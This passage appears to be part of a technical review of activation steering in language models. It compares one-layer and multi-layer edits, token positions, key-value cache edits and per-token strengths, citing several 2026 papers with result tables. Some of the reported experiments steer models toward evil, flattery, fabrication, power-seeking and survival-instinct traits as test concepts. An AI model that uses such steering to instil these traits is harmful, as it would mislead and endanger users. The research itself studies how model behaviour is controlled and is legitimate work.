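With α = 0.12, the method adds 6 units where the stream has length 50 and 12 units where it has length 100. Each addition is the same fraction of the stream's length at its layer, but the additions accumulate. If both point in the same direction, their total at the second layer is 18 units, or 18% of the stream's length instead of 12%. The total is about 13.4 units if they are at right angles and 6 if they point in opposite directions. The same settings can therefore produce very different total changes, depending on how far the direction drifts between layers.

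Even well-matched directions can interfere, because researchers usually fit each vector on activations from unsteered runs. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes this problem for several personality traits, each steered at its own layer. The first edit shifts the activations that reach the second steered layer, and the second vector may no longer point towards its trait there. The text then follows the intended traits less closely and becomes less coherent. Fitting each vector with the earlier edits switched on would remove this mismatch.

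### Joy at four layers

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* reports a 26-fold gap between steering at the most readable layer and steering at the most effective band, which comes from comparing a vector added at one layer with vectors added at four. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, sound and images. The joy direction was computed separately at each layer, and each added vector was 12% as long as the residual stream vector at that point. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that the model's answers to 30 neutral prompts expressed joy.

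| Steered layers | Change in joy probability | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | 0.39 to 0.69 | −0.10 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.004 to 0.31 | −0.07 |
| 27 (most readable) | +0.02 | −0.08 to 0.13 | +0.02 |

The paper attributes the effect more to the position of the layers than to their number. Moving a single addition from layer 27 to layer 18 made the effect about seven times as large, and going from layer 18 alone to four layers multiplied it by another 3.6. But in absolute terms the move added 0.13 and the three extra layers added 0.40, so the number of layers looks more important if one compares differences instead of ratios.

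The four-layer version also received four additions of the same relative size, so its dose (the total size of an intervention, summed over the layers and token positions it changes) was much larger. Suppose each addition is 10 units along a fixed direction and no layer responds to it. The first two rows below correspond to the paper's comparison, and the other two are controls that would separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of the dose.

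| Addition | Layer 12 reads | Layer 20 reads | Layer 26 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units after each of layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 units after layer 18 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 units after layer 18 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2.5 units after each of layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

The first and third rows end with the same total change, but the intermediate layers receive different amounts. If steering at four layers still worked better in that comparison, the advantage would come from when the change is added rather than its final size.

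The paper also reports results from steering 12 selected pairs of layers. For joy, steering both layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects in eight pairs, and for anger it did in seven. The strongest pairs combined layers 14, 18 and 22. For sadness, however, six pairs did worse than the best single layer.

Steering at two layers can raise a probability by more than the sum of the separate gains even if the layers don't interact, because probability doesn't increase linearly with log-odds. Suppose each addition raises the log-odds of joy by 2, starting from a probability of 1%. One addition raises the probability to about 7%, and two raise it to about 36%. The combined gain is 35 points, while the separate gains total 12. Doubling the addition at one layer could produce the same increase.

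Steering at four layers did not always work, either. Phi-4-Multimodal responded almost as strongly as Qwen (+0.42), but in a third model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, the effect was +0.02, with an interval that included zero. Steering in the wrong part of the network probably doesn't explain this failure, because the steered layers were 14, 18, 22 and 27, and the best single layer in a separate scan was layer 19.

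### Linking features across layers

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tried to choose directions that work together. They used existing SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They linked a latent at one of these layers to a latent at the next if both were active on the same prompt and their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.10. They then counted how much more often each link occurred on prompts showing the behaviour, such as toxic ones, than on contrasting prompts, and kept the 30 links most specific to the behaviour. At each layer, the steering vector is the average decoder direction of the latents in those links. The method multiplies this vector by λ before adding it, and a negative λ is used to suppress the behaviour.

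The cosine threshold of 0.10 is well above chance for vectors with thousands of entries, but it defines alignment loosely, since two directions with that similarity are 84 degrees apart. The threshold is better at excluding opposed pairs than at finding pairs that reinforce each other.

Saadatinia and colleagues compared the method with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference-in-means vector, and with several other methods. For each method, they reported the steering strength that reduced the behaviour most while keeping the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value. The numbers below are reductions in each behaviour's average score. A dash means that no strength reduced the score by at least 0.02 within the perplexity limits.

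| Model and behaviour | CAA, one layer | CAA, several layers | CircuitSteer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity (web prompts) | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.113 | 0.119 |
| Gemma, toxicity (comments) | – | – | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Gemma, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Gemma, sycophancy | – | – | 0.057 | – |
| Llama, toxicity (web prompts) | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama, toxicity (comments) | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.077 |
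| Llama, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.091 | 0.147 |
| Llama, sycophancy | – | – | 0.156 | 0.356 |

CAA at several layers did better than CAA at one layer in four of the five cases where both worked. But the multi-layer version edited the last three layers of each model, where little computation remains for an edit to influence. CircuitSteer was the only method that worked in all eight cases, but another method beat it in five of them. Inference-time intervention, which edits 20 attention heads chosen with probes, did best in four of those five. A plain instruction in the prompt also reduced Llama's sycophancy more than CircuitSteer did (0.202 against 0.156).

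To find out which parts of the method mattered, Saadatinia and colleagues removed them one at a time, at a fixed strength for each model:

| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No alignment condition | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only links with opposed directions | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
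| One middle layer only | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Random projection in place of the SAE | – | 0.062 | – | – |

Steering with opposed directions did worse than the full method in every case, which is consistent with the directions partly cancelling. The evidence for requiring alignment is more mixed, since dropping that condition helped slightly on Gemma's toxicity. Steering at one layer matched the full method on Llama's toxicity and clearly beat it on Llama's sycophancy. Gemma's sycophancy was the only case in which every part of the method helped.

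The toxicity results are noisy. The reduction had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across prompts, so an average over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. On Gemma, random directions achieved most of the full method's reduction. In the toxicity test, Llama's steered text had only 0.12 times its normal perplexity. This can be a sign of repetition, and repetitive text may score as less toxic without being any better.

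Saadatinia and colleagues also applied CAA at the same layers as CircuitSteer, to test whether CircuitSteer's advantage came simply from using more layers. On Gemma at λ = −3, CircuitSteer reduced toxicity by 0.040 with one layer and by 0.086 with four. CAA reduced it by 0.101 in both cases, but perplexity rose from 1.31 times the normal value with one layer to 6.37 times with four. They conclude that extra layers help only when the directions are aligned.

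The same numbers could also result from additions accumulating across layers. The first addition may have achieved all of CAA's toxicity reduction, so that the later ones only damaged the text. Using the same λ for both methods doesn't make their additions the same size, because an average of decoder directions and a difference in means generally have different lengths. With one layer, CAA stayed within the perplexity limit and reduced toxicity more than CircuitSteer did with four.

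When Saadatinia and colleagues varied the steering strength λ on toxicity, CAA at all four layers reached a reduction of 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's best. But CAA stayed within the perplexity limit at only one of the six non-zero strengths, while CircuitSteer stayed within it at all six. On sycophancy, CAA exceeded the limit at all six. This makes CircuitSteer easier to tune, though CAA might also have had a usable range at smaller values of λ.

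A test on the larger Qwen3.5-27B gives better evidence that spreading steering across layers can help. CAA at several layers reduced toxicity by 0.241 at λ = −1, while CAA at one layer reduced it by 0.209 at λ = −4. If the multi-layer version used three layers, as on the smaller models, it achieved this with three quarters of the single-layer version's nominal dose. However, the single layer may have been a poor choice, and the vectors at different layers may have had different lengths.

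### One scoring function for all layers

CircuitSteer selects compatible directions from dictionaries that others trained separately. In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) instead train one function to score a concept at every layer. They normalise each layer's vector to remove differences in length, project it into a shared space with far fewer dimensions, and apply a small scale and shift specific to that layer. A small neural network f then gives a positive score if the concept is present and a negative score if it is absent.

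The steering direction at layer l is the gradient of this score with respect to h(l), the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest. It differs between layers because each layer has its own scale and shift. Unlike a fixed steering vector, it also depends on the current value of h(l), so a later edit can adjust to changes from earlier edits.

On Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues compared a scorer trained and used at one layer, separate scorers at several layers, and the shared scorer at those layers. Each question had two options, so chance is about 50%. The second number in each cell is the share of questions on which steering moved the model towards the intended answer.

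| Concept | One layer | Several layers, separate scorers | Several layers, shared scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking wealth | 66.6 / 70.8 | 76.4 / 68.8 | 86.8 / 87.6 |
| Seeking power | 65.2 / 70.0 | 77.6 / 70.8 | 83.8 / 77.6 |
| Survival instinct | 78.2 / 57.4 | 74.6 / 62.2 | 82.6 / 78.6 |
| Narcissism | 50.2 / 50.2 | 50.2 / 50.2 | 90.2 / 87.6 |

The separate and shared scorers edit the same number of layers, so the number of additions can't explain the difference between them. Separate scorers improved accuracy for wealth and power but lowered it for survival instinct. In the same study, ordinary CAA gained little from extra layers. Its average accuracy rose from 61.9% to 64.3% on Llama and from 66.3% to 66.8% on Qwen3 14B.

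The shared scorer's advantage may come partly from better training, since it learns from all the layers together. On narcissism, the separate scorers had no effect however many layers they were used to steer, which suggests that they had not found a useful direction. Steering with the shared scorer at only one layer would show how much of the gain comes from the training and how much from editing several layers.

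### Small sets of interacting neurons

Another way to limit the dose is to edit only a few neurons. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in the outputs of attention heads that would make a model perform a task, such as answering "Ecuador" with "Quito", without being told what the task was. They edited only the last token of the prompt and scored only the first token of the answer.

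The first step was to measure how much each neuron's activation differed between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. Multiplying this difference by a gradient gives an estimate of how much adding it to the neuron's activation would help the model give the right answer. Each estimate assumes that the other neurons are unedited, so simply keeping the neurons with the highest estimates would ignore how the edits interact.

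Suppose a model copies a value x into two neurons and multiplies them, so the output is x². If x = 3, the output is 9. Adding 1 to x before the copying raises the output to 16, a gain of 7. Adding 2 to just one of the copies raises it to 15, a gain of 6. Making both edits gives (4 + 2) × 4 = 24, a gain of 15, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra 2 is the product of the two edits (1 × 2), so testing each edit alone can't reveal it.

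Ernst and colleagues therefore recalculate the estimates with the current edits in place, change which neurons they edit and how strongly, and repeat this for up to 50 steps. They compared the result with function vectors, which combine the average outputs of important attention heads into one vector and add it to the residual stream at a single layer. Average accuracy over six tasks of each kind was:

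| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, answer not in prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, answer in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer not in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% |
| Function vector at its best layer | 57% | 63% | 33% | 43% |
| 64 neurons, chosen once | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| 64 neurons, chosen repeatedly | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% |

Sixty-four neurons are less than 0.1% of those available. The total strength of the edits differed between methods, but no method was consistently the strongest, so total strength probably doesn't explain the gap. Optimisation explains part of it, because the repeated search adjusts every neuron's strength to produce the right answers, while a function vector is built from averages. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of using several layers.

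Ernst and colleagues also ran the same search with all the neurons confined to one layer, a third of the way up the model. Spreading the neurons over many layers was clearly better when there were fewer than 64, but with 64 or more, one layer was enough for an effective edit.

The unrestricted search may do better at small sizes partly because it has many more candidates when choosing the best eight neurons. Qwen3 8B has 4,096 of these neurons in one layer and 147,456 in all 36. The single layer was also the same for every task, although the unrestricted search mostly chose neurons in the middle and later layers. A better layer might have needed fewer than 64 neurons.

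Editing 64 neurons steered open-ended writing about as well as older steering vectors did, but the best results required editing many more. Edits to 256 neurons in Gemma 2 9B mostly used neurons in the later middle and late layers, and 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the successful edits for 150 concepts. Much of a distributed edit may therefore act on neurons that help express many concepts, and only the rest may be specific to the intended one.

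### A null result on a coarse scale

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered answers about climate policy towards one of four values, such as factual accuracy or social justice. Scores differed by less than 1 point out of 10 whether they steered at one, three, five or six layers. They took this to mean that one layer captures most of the effect, and used a single layer in their main experiments.

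However, the scale hardly detected steering. Steering strength explained less than 3% of the variation in these scores, but when judges chose which of two answers emphasised a value more, steered answers won 55–65% of the time. The scores therefore can't show whether steering six layers works better than steering one, and Pan and colleagues did not report that comparison with paired judgments.

A common suggestion for steering several concepts is to give each its own layer. One experiment tested this with four values, using paired judgments to measure how much more often steering increased emphasis on the intended value than on the other three. The difference was 1.5 percentage points when each value had its own layer, compared with 5.9 when the vectors were added at one layer without any correction. The directions for the values overlap by similar amounts at neighbouring layers, so moving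 a vector to another layer leaves the overlap about the same.

Correcting for the overlap at a single layer worked better. Suppose two value directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7. Adding 1 unit of the first also adds 0.7 units along the second. Adding 1.96 units of the first and subtracting 1.37 units of the second gives a change of 1 along the first and 0 along the second. Applying this correction to all four values raised the difference to 14.0 percentage points. The choice of coefficients evidently mattered more than the choice of layers for keeping values apart.

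### When extra layers help

The effect of steering a single layer depends first on which layer it is. *Steering at the Source* (2026) added persona vectors to the output of one attention or MLP component at a time, always with the same coefficient. Only one attention layer strengthened the persona substantially. This was layer 14 in a Llama model and layer 20 in a Qwen model, or layer 19 for a tendency to hallucinate. The persona vectors also changed structure at a specific layer. If one component writes most of a concept, an edit there can affect nearly every later use of it. Spreading the edit over neighbouring layers would then make it stronger but affect few additional uses of the concept.

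When the size of each edit is limited, spreading edits across layers tends to work better. Ernst and colleagues saw this when they allowed edits to only a few neurons. The same may be true of steering vectors if a large addition at one layer makes the text incoherent before it changes the behaviour enough, since several smaller additions can reach the same total more gradually. A test would need to compare one-layer and all-layer steering at the same total strength or at equal coherence.

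Steering at extra layers is also more likely to help when the vectors are chosen jointly. *First-Order Steering* (2026) computes vectors for all layers together and avoids the usual damage to the text, but it still found that the benefit of steering at every layer depended on the model. It also measures how widely an intervention is spread, using an effective layer count. This count equals K if the vectors have equal length at K layers and are zero elsewhere. An edit to 32 layers could have a count of three or four if most of its length is in a few of them.

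The best layers may also differ between inputs. Lawson and colleagues found that the layer where a latent was most active changed from prompt to prompt, so steering at a fixed set of several layers could help simply because the set is more likely to include the right one. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) instead presents a method that ranks the layers for each prompt, steers at several of the highest-ranked ones, and can refrain from steering when it seems unwise. The method chooses the layers and the steering strength separately. If choosing layers for each prompt proves reliable, steering at one or two layers might work as well as a fixed schedule that uses many.

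## Steering at several token positions, with a strength for each token

After choosing which layers to steer, an experimenter still has to choose which tokens to steer and how strongly to steer each one. The usual options are the last prompt token, all prompt tokens, the generated tokens, or all prompt and generated tokens. The experimenter can also edit the keys and values already stored for the prompt.

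### What each option can change

Suppose a four-layer model processes a five-token prompt and then three tokens of its own answer, so the grid has four rows and eight columns. The table shows how many cells each option can change besides the ones it edits, assuming the text stays the same.

| Edit | Cells edited | Further cells reached | First answer token it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, after layer 2 | 1 | 8 | first |
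| All prompt tokens, after layer 2 | 5 | 16 | first |
| All answer tokens, after layer 2 | 3 | 6 | second |
| All tokens, after layer 2 | 8 | 16 | first |
| Stored keys and values of the last prompt token, all layers | 0 | 12 | second |

The model predicts each token from the activations at the previous position, so the first answer token depends on the activations at the last prompt token. Steering only the answer tokens therefore can't change the first one. If only the last prompt token is steered, any other prompt positions that carry the concept remain unedited, and later tokens can still attend to them.

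In practice, the edit also changes the text. Each changed word has a different starting vector, which can affect every layer at later token positions, so a single edit can influence a long answer.

### How much strength each position tolerates

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added difference-in-means vectors at four choices of position. For each choice, they looked for the smallest multiple of the vector that corrupted most answers, for example by causing heavy repetition. Answers were limited to 32 tokens.

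| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All answer tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are breaking points, so a useful strength would normally be lower. They don't follow the total amount added across tokens. With a 20-token prompt, a multiple of 5 on every prompt token adds 100 vectors, while a multiple of 50 on 32 answer tokens adds 1,600. This is possibly because the last two options in the 50–80 range leave most or all of the prompt intact, so the model can still read the question. The numbers are round and serve mainly to set the range of later experiments, but the differences are too large to ignore. Comparing two positions at the same multiple would be misleading, since 5 is the limit for steering all prompt tokens and at most a tenth of the limit for steering only the last one.

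The effect of steering can differ even between neighbouring tokens. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B write multiple-choice questions, and found that it tended to make A the correct option. They took 200 cases where it had done so and steered it towards B at the end of the question, before it wrote the options. Steering the second-to-last token at layer 13 moved the correct answer to B in over 22% of cases. Steering the last token did so in at most 16–17% of cases, at layers 1 and 2.

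Tang and colleagues suggest that the last token is usually a question mark, whose vector varies too little between questions to give a good steering direction. Yet in most of the models they probed, the last token was among the best places to read the answer's position. The steering results differ by only about ten questions out of 200, and each is the best result from many layers, so the ranking could differ in another sample.

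How well steering works also depends on which token supplies the steering vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared tokens in the header, the formatting that opens the model's turn in a chat. Vectors for moods steered successfully about 73% of the time when taken from the header's first token, and 99% of the time when taken from its last, two tokens later.

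### A brief edit at the start

Steering every token may be unnecessary if a changed word can carry the effect forward. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only a short span beginning at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering a few tokens, or even one, often kept much of the control that came from steering the whole answer, and it damaged the model's general abilities less. Steering a short span also worked for instructions about the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

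They connect this to prompting, where an instruction also enters once, at the start. Suppose an attention head gives the last prompt token a weight of 2 (before the weights are scaled to sum to one) and reads the value 1 from it. Another token has weight 2 and value 0. Adding an instruction token with weight 6 and value 9 makes the head's output

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 6 × 9) / 10 = 5.6

Giving the last prompt token weight 8 and value 7 produces the same output, (8 × 7 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 5.6, without the extra token. Zhu and Zhu prove that adding a single vector to the token can make both changes if some direction changes how well the token's key matches the current query without changing the token's value.

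The match is exact only for certain queries. If a later token's query gave the original token a weight of 6 and the instruction a weight of 2, the combined value would have to be 3 instead of 7. The error bound grows as queries get farther from the ones that match exactly, and longer instructions are generally harder to match. The proof covers attention at one layer, so it doesn't show that steering one token can reproduce a prompt's effect on the whole model.

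Steering can also do harm if it continues past the tokens where it helps. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors at the last layer mainly promoted an opening word such as "To" or "Step". Starting the answer with that word could work better than steering, plausibly because the vector also disturbed later tokens.

### Editing stored keys and values

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edited this cache once, at one prompt token and at every layer, to make models reason step by step. They computed the steering vectors from the difference between prompts whose worked examples included reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only answers. They also added a neutral token, such as a line break, after the edited one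 so that the edit could affect the first word of the answer.

Unlike additions to the residual stream, edits to the cache at several layers don't build on one another within the edited column, because the model has already computed that column. Belitsky and colleagues conclude that cache steering avoids the amplification that makes other steering unstable. But the effects can add up in later tokens. If a later token attends to the edited token with a weight of 0.1 at each of ten layers, and each edited value has 10 extra units, the later token receives 1 unit per layer and 10 in all.

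The experiments covered six models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of reasoning questions. Cache steering was more accurate than ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons, by about 1 percentage point on average. It was more accurate than the instruction "Let's think step by step" in 13 of 24. Since the cache edits covered every layer and ordinary edits usually cover one, the comparison with activation steering doesn't isolate the benefit of using the cache. The effect did last, with Llama 3.1 8B's answers growing from 156 to 297 tokens on average, compared with 175 for the instruction. The model took 10 milliseconds per token, which the cache edit barely changed and steering at every step raised to about 15.

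Researchers disagree about whether to edit keys or values. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, tried to make Qwen3 8B write more careful code by adding differences computed from examples to both its keys and values. Only 27% of the outputs remained valid code. Many models rotate each key, but not each value, by an angle that depends on its token's position, so adding keys from different positions mixes incompatible rotations. Editing only the values kept all outputs valid and raised the score for careful coding from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9. Putting the same examples in the prompt raised it to 3.67. Editing only the middle 12 of the 36 layers worked as well as editing them all. The test had only 15 tasks, and adding 3 times the difference instead of 2 made most of the code invalid.

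Belitsky and colleagues edited keys successfully, but at a single token and with a coefficient of about 0.3, compared with 6 for values. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that scaling keys improved instruction following more than scaling values did. Pustovit's objection doesn't apply to scaling, because multiplying a key by a number leaves its rotation unchanged.

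Scaling values also makes it possible to change one token's contribution without changing the others'. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Doubling the first weight and rescaling gives about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, which weakens the other two tokens. Doubling the first token's value doubles its contribution and leaves theirs unchanged. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions. In heads where the user's text influenced the next word more than the developer's text did, it scaled the user's values down and the developer's up. The models followed the developer in 4–18% of cases before this change and 70–92% after it. Adding a sentence stressing that the model must always obey the constraint achieved at most 32%. Scaling the values this way requires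 knowing which parts of the prompt conflict.

Steering can also add entries to the cache instead of editing existing ones. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned a written reminder into extra keys and values at selected layers only. On a personality questionnaire, this beat a constant steering vector for both models tested and a visible prompt for one. When the style had to change partway through a conversation, the constant vector did slightly better on Llama 3.1 8B.

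### Which tokens need steering

Most steering adds the same vector to every token it covers. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the share of answer tokens that a method can steer and compares ways of choosing them. Its simpler method steers the tokens whose activations point least towards the target behaviour. If five tokens score 3, −1, 2, 0 and 4 on this measure and the limit is two, it steers the second and fourth. Another method also considers recent tokens, so it steers more when activations keep drifting away from the target than when a single token scores low.

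On two models and three behaviours, these methods changed behaviour more than other ways of allocating the same budget, especially when the budget was small, and they preserved fluency best. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) varies the size of the edit instead. It shifts each token whose reading ρ is below a boundary m by 2α(m − ρ), so the shift grows with the token's distance below the boundary, and it leaves tokens above the boundary unchanged.

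Both approaches assume that steering should go where the behaviour is weakest. A prompt distributes its influence differently.

### A prompt as an edit at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as a kind of activation steering that the model performs on itself. Suppose an instruction to flatter the user produces a flattering answer. They run the model on that same answer twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it, and subtract:

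Δ(l, t) = h(l, t) with the instruction − h(l, t) without it

Because the answer is the same in both runs, Δ is the instruction's effect on token t up to layer l. Adding Δ to the second run at that layer would reproduce the prompted activations exactly. A constant steering vector could do the same only if Δ had the same direction and length at every token.

The length varies greatly from token to token. In Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction had strong effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and almost none at many other tokens. Information from the instruction can reach an answer token only through attention, which depends on that token's own query. The second half of a word such as "awareness" is also largely determined by the first half, so an instruction to flatter has little to change there.

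Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the token's own activation set the strength:

λ(h) = ReLU(h·w + b)

h ← h + α λ(h) z

Here z is the steering direction, w and b form a small probe, and α sets the overall strength. If h·w + b is 5 at one token and −2 at the next, steering adds 5αz at the first and nothing at the second. The parameters w, b and z are trained either to make the steered activations match the prompted ones or to make the prompted answer more likely. Steering can be applied at one layer or at all layers, in which case each layer has its own w, b and z, and all of them are trained together.

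### One layer or all layers, constant or varying strength

They tested four versions on three traits: evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. For each version, they adjusted α until the steered model's answers were as coherent as the prompted model's, then scored how strongly the steered answers showed the trait, out of 100. All four versions below learned to match the prompted activations.

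| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, strength set per token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, strength set per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

This comparison holds coherence equal, which many studies of multi-layer steering do not do. With constant strength, steering all layers instead of one added 35–41 points. Varying the strength by token added 9–25 points when steering one layer but made little difference when steering all layers.

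The all-layer versions learn a vector for every layer, so some of the gain may come from the extra parameters rather than from spreading the edit. The steered layers came mostly from earlier work with a simpler method and may not have been the best ones for trained vectors. Training itself made a large difference, since an ordinary difference-in-means vector at one layer scored only 29–35.

When Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to fall to 80 out of 100, steering one layer with varying strength scored 83–99, close to the 95–99 of the all-layer versions. So steering one layer could produce the traits, but with a greater loss of coherence.

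The pattern was different for instructions about format and language. These versions learned to make the prompted answer more likely, and the table shows the percentage of instructions followed.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, constant strength | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, strength set per token | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
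| All layers, constant strength | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, strength set per token | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

In this test, steering one layer with a strength for each token beat constant steering at all layers on three of the four models, and on Mistral it also slightly beat the prompt. Constant steering at one layer failed almost completely, but this probably exaggerates the benefit of varying the strength, because the test fixed α at 1 and a larger value might have helped. Adding one-layer steering with a strength for each token to the prompt raised Gemma 2 9B from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, though the other three models lost 2–6 points of coherence.

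Steering a single layer did well again on AxBench, a benchmark that covers hundreds of concepts and scores steering from 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 9B, a constant vector at one layer scored 0.903 when trained to match activations, and varying its strength didn't help. Steering all layers scored 1.053 with constant strength and 1.120 with varying strength when trained the same way, but 0.757 and 0.827 when trained on the answers alone. Prompting scored 1.075. The training method could therefore matter more than whether one layer or many are steered. The concepts came from SAE latents at layer 20, which may favour steering at a single layer. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the best one-layer version scored 0.618, the best all-layer version 0.871 and prompting 0.731.

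### How later layers reshape a constant edit

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduced the activations of a prompted model. They divided the length of the difference between the method's effect and the prompt's effect by the length of the prompt's effect. Without steering, this relative error is 1.

One-layer steering raised the error above 1 at the edited layer. A helpful edit can do this. Suppose a prompt moves two tokens by 10 and 1 units along some direction, and a constant vector moves both by 4. The errors are 0.6 and 3, which average 1.8, because the second token ends up much further from its prompted state than it would be without the edit.

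In later layers, however, the error fell below 1. In the examples Heyman and Vandeputte show, a constant edit at layer 16 had begun to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern by layer 26, with strong effects at some tokens and weak effects at others. They infer that later layers redistribute the edit towards the tokens where a prompt would have acted. An experimenter may not need to find the right tokens, then, as long as enough layers remain after the edit.

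The falling error alone is weaker evidence of redistribution, because a prompt's effect grows with depth. If the effect on two tokens grew from 10 and 1 units to 20 and 5 while the edit stayed at 4 on both, the average relative error would fall from 1.8 to 0.5 without any redistribution. The change in the pattern across tokens is harder to explain by this growth, but it comes from a few examples. The correction was also partial, and one-layer steering still produced weaker traits than all-layer steering at equal coherence.

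All-layer steering came much closer to the prompted activations. From layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onwards, the version that varied its strength and was trained to match activations produced activations closer to the original prompt's than differently worded prompts for the same trait did. But the all-layer versions reached similar activations with quite different vectors, which were nearly at right angles to the one-layer vectors. So we can't infer what a prompt adds at a layer from a vector that steers successfully there.

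*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a separate experiment, in which models had to track a changing state. A steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases. However, the change it made was 2.19 times as large as the change the model usually makes when it writes that state, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.254.

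### What one direction cannot imitate

The probe can change how far each token moves, but at any one layer every token moves along the same direction z, so the edit is rank-1. Suppose an instruction moves one token by (4, 0) and a later token by (0, 4). The best compromise is a direction halfway between them, which moves each token by (2, 2). This leaves an error of about 2.8 out of 4 at each token, and changing the strengths can't reduce it.

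For several of the format instructions, training to match the prompted activations barely reduced the error, which suggests that their effects need more than one direction. Training on the answers worked better for these instructions, since it doesn't require the intermediate activations to match.

Some instructions also contain a number or a phrase, such as a request for exactly three sections. A single vector for "use sections" cannot represent the number three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five types of instruction with such details, one-layer steering with varying strength beat prompting on two of the four models, and the all-layer version beat it on three. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting still beat the best steering method, 85.4% to 78.7%. They suggest allowing several directions per layer as a next step.
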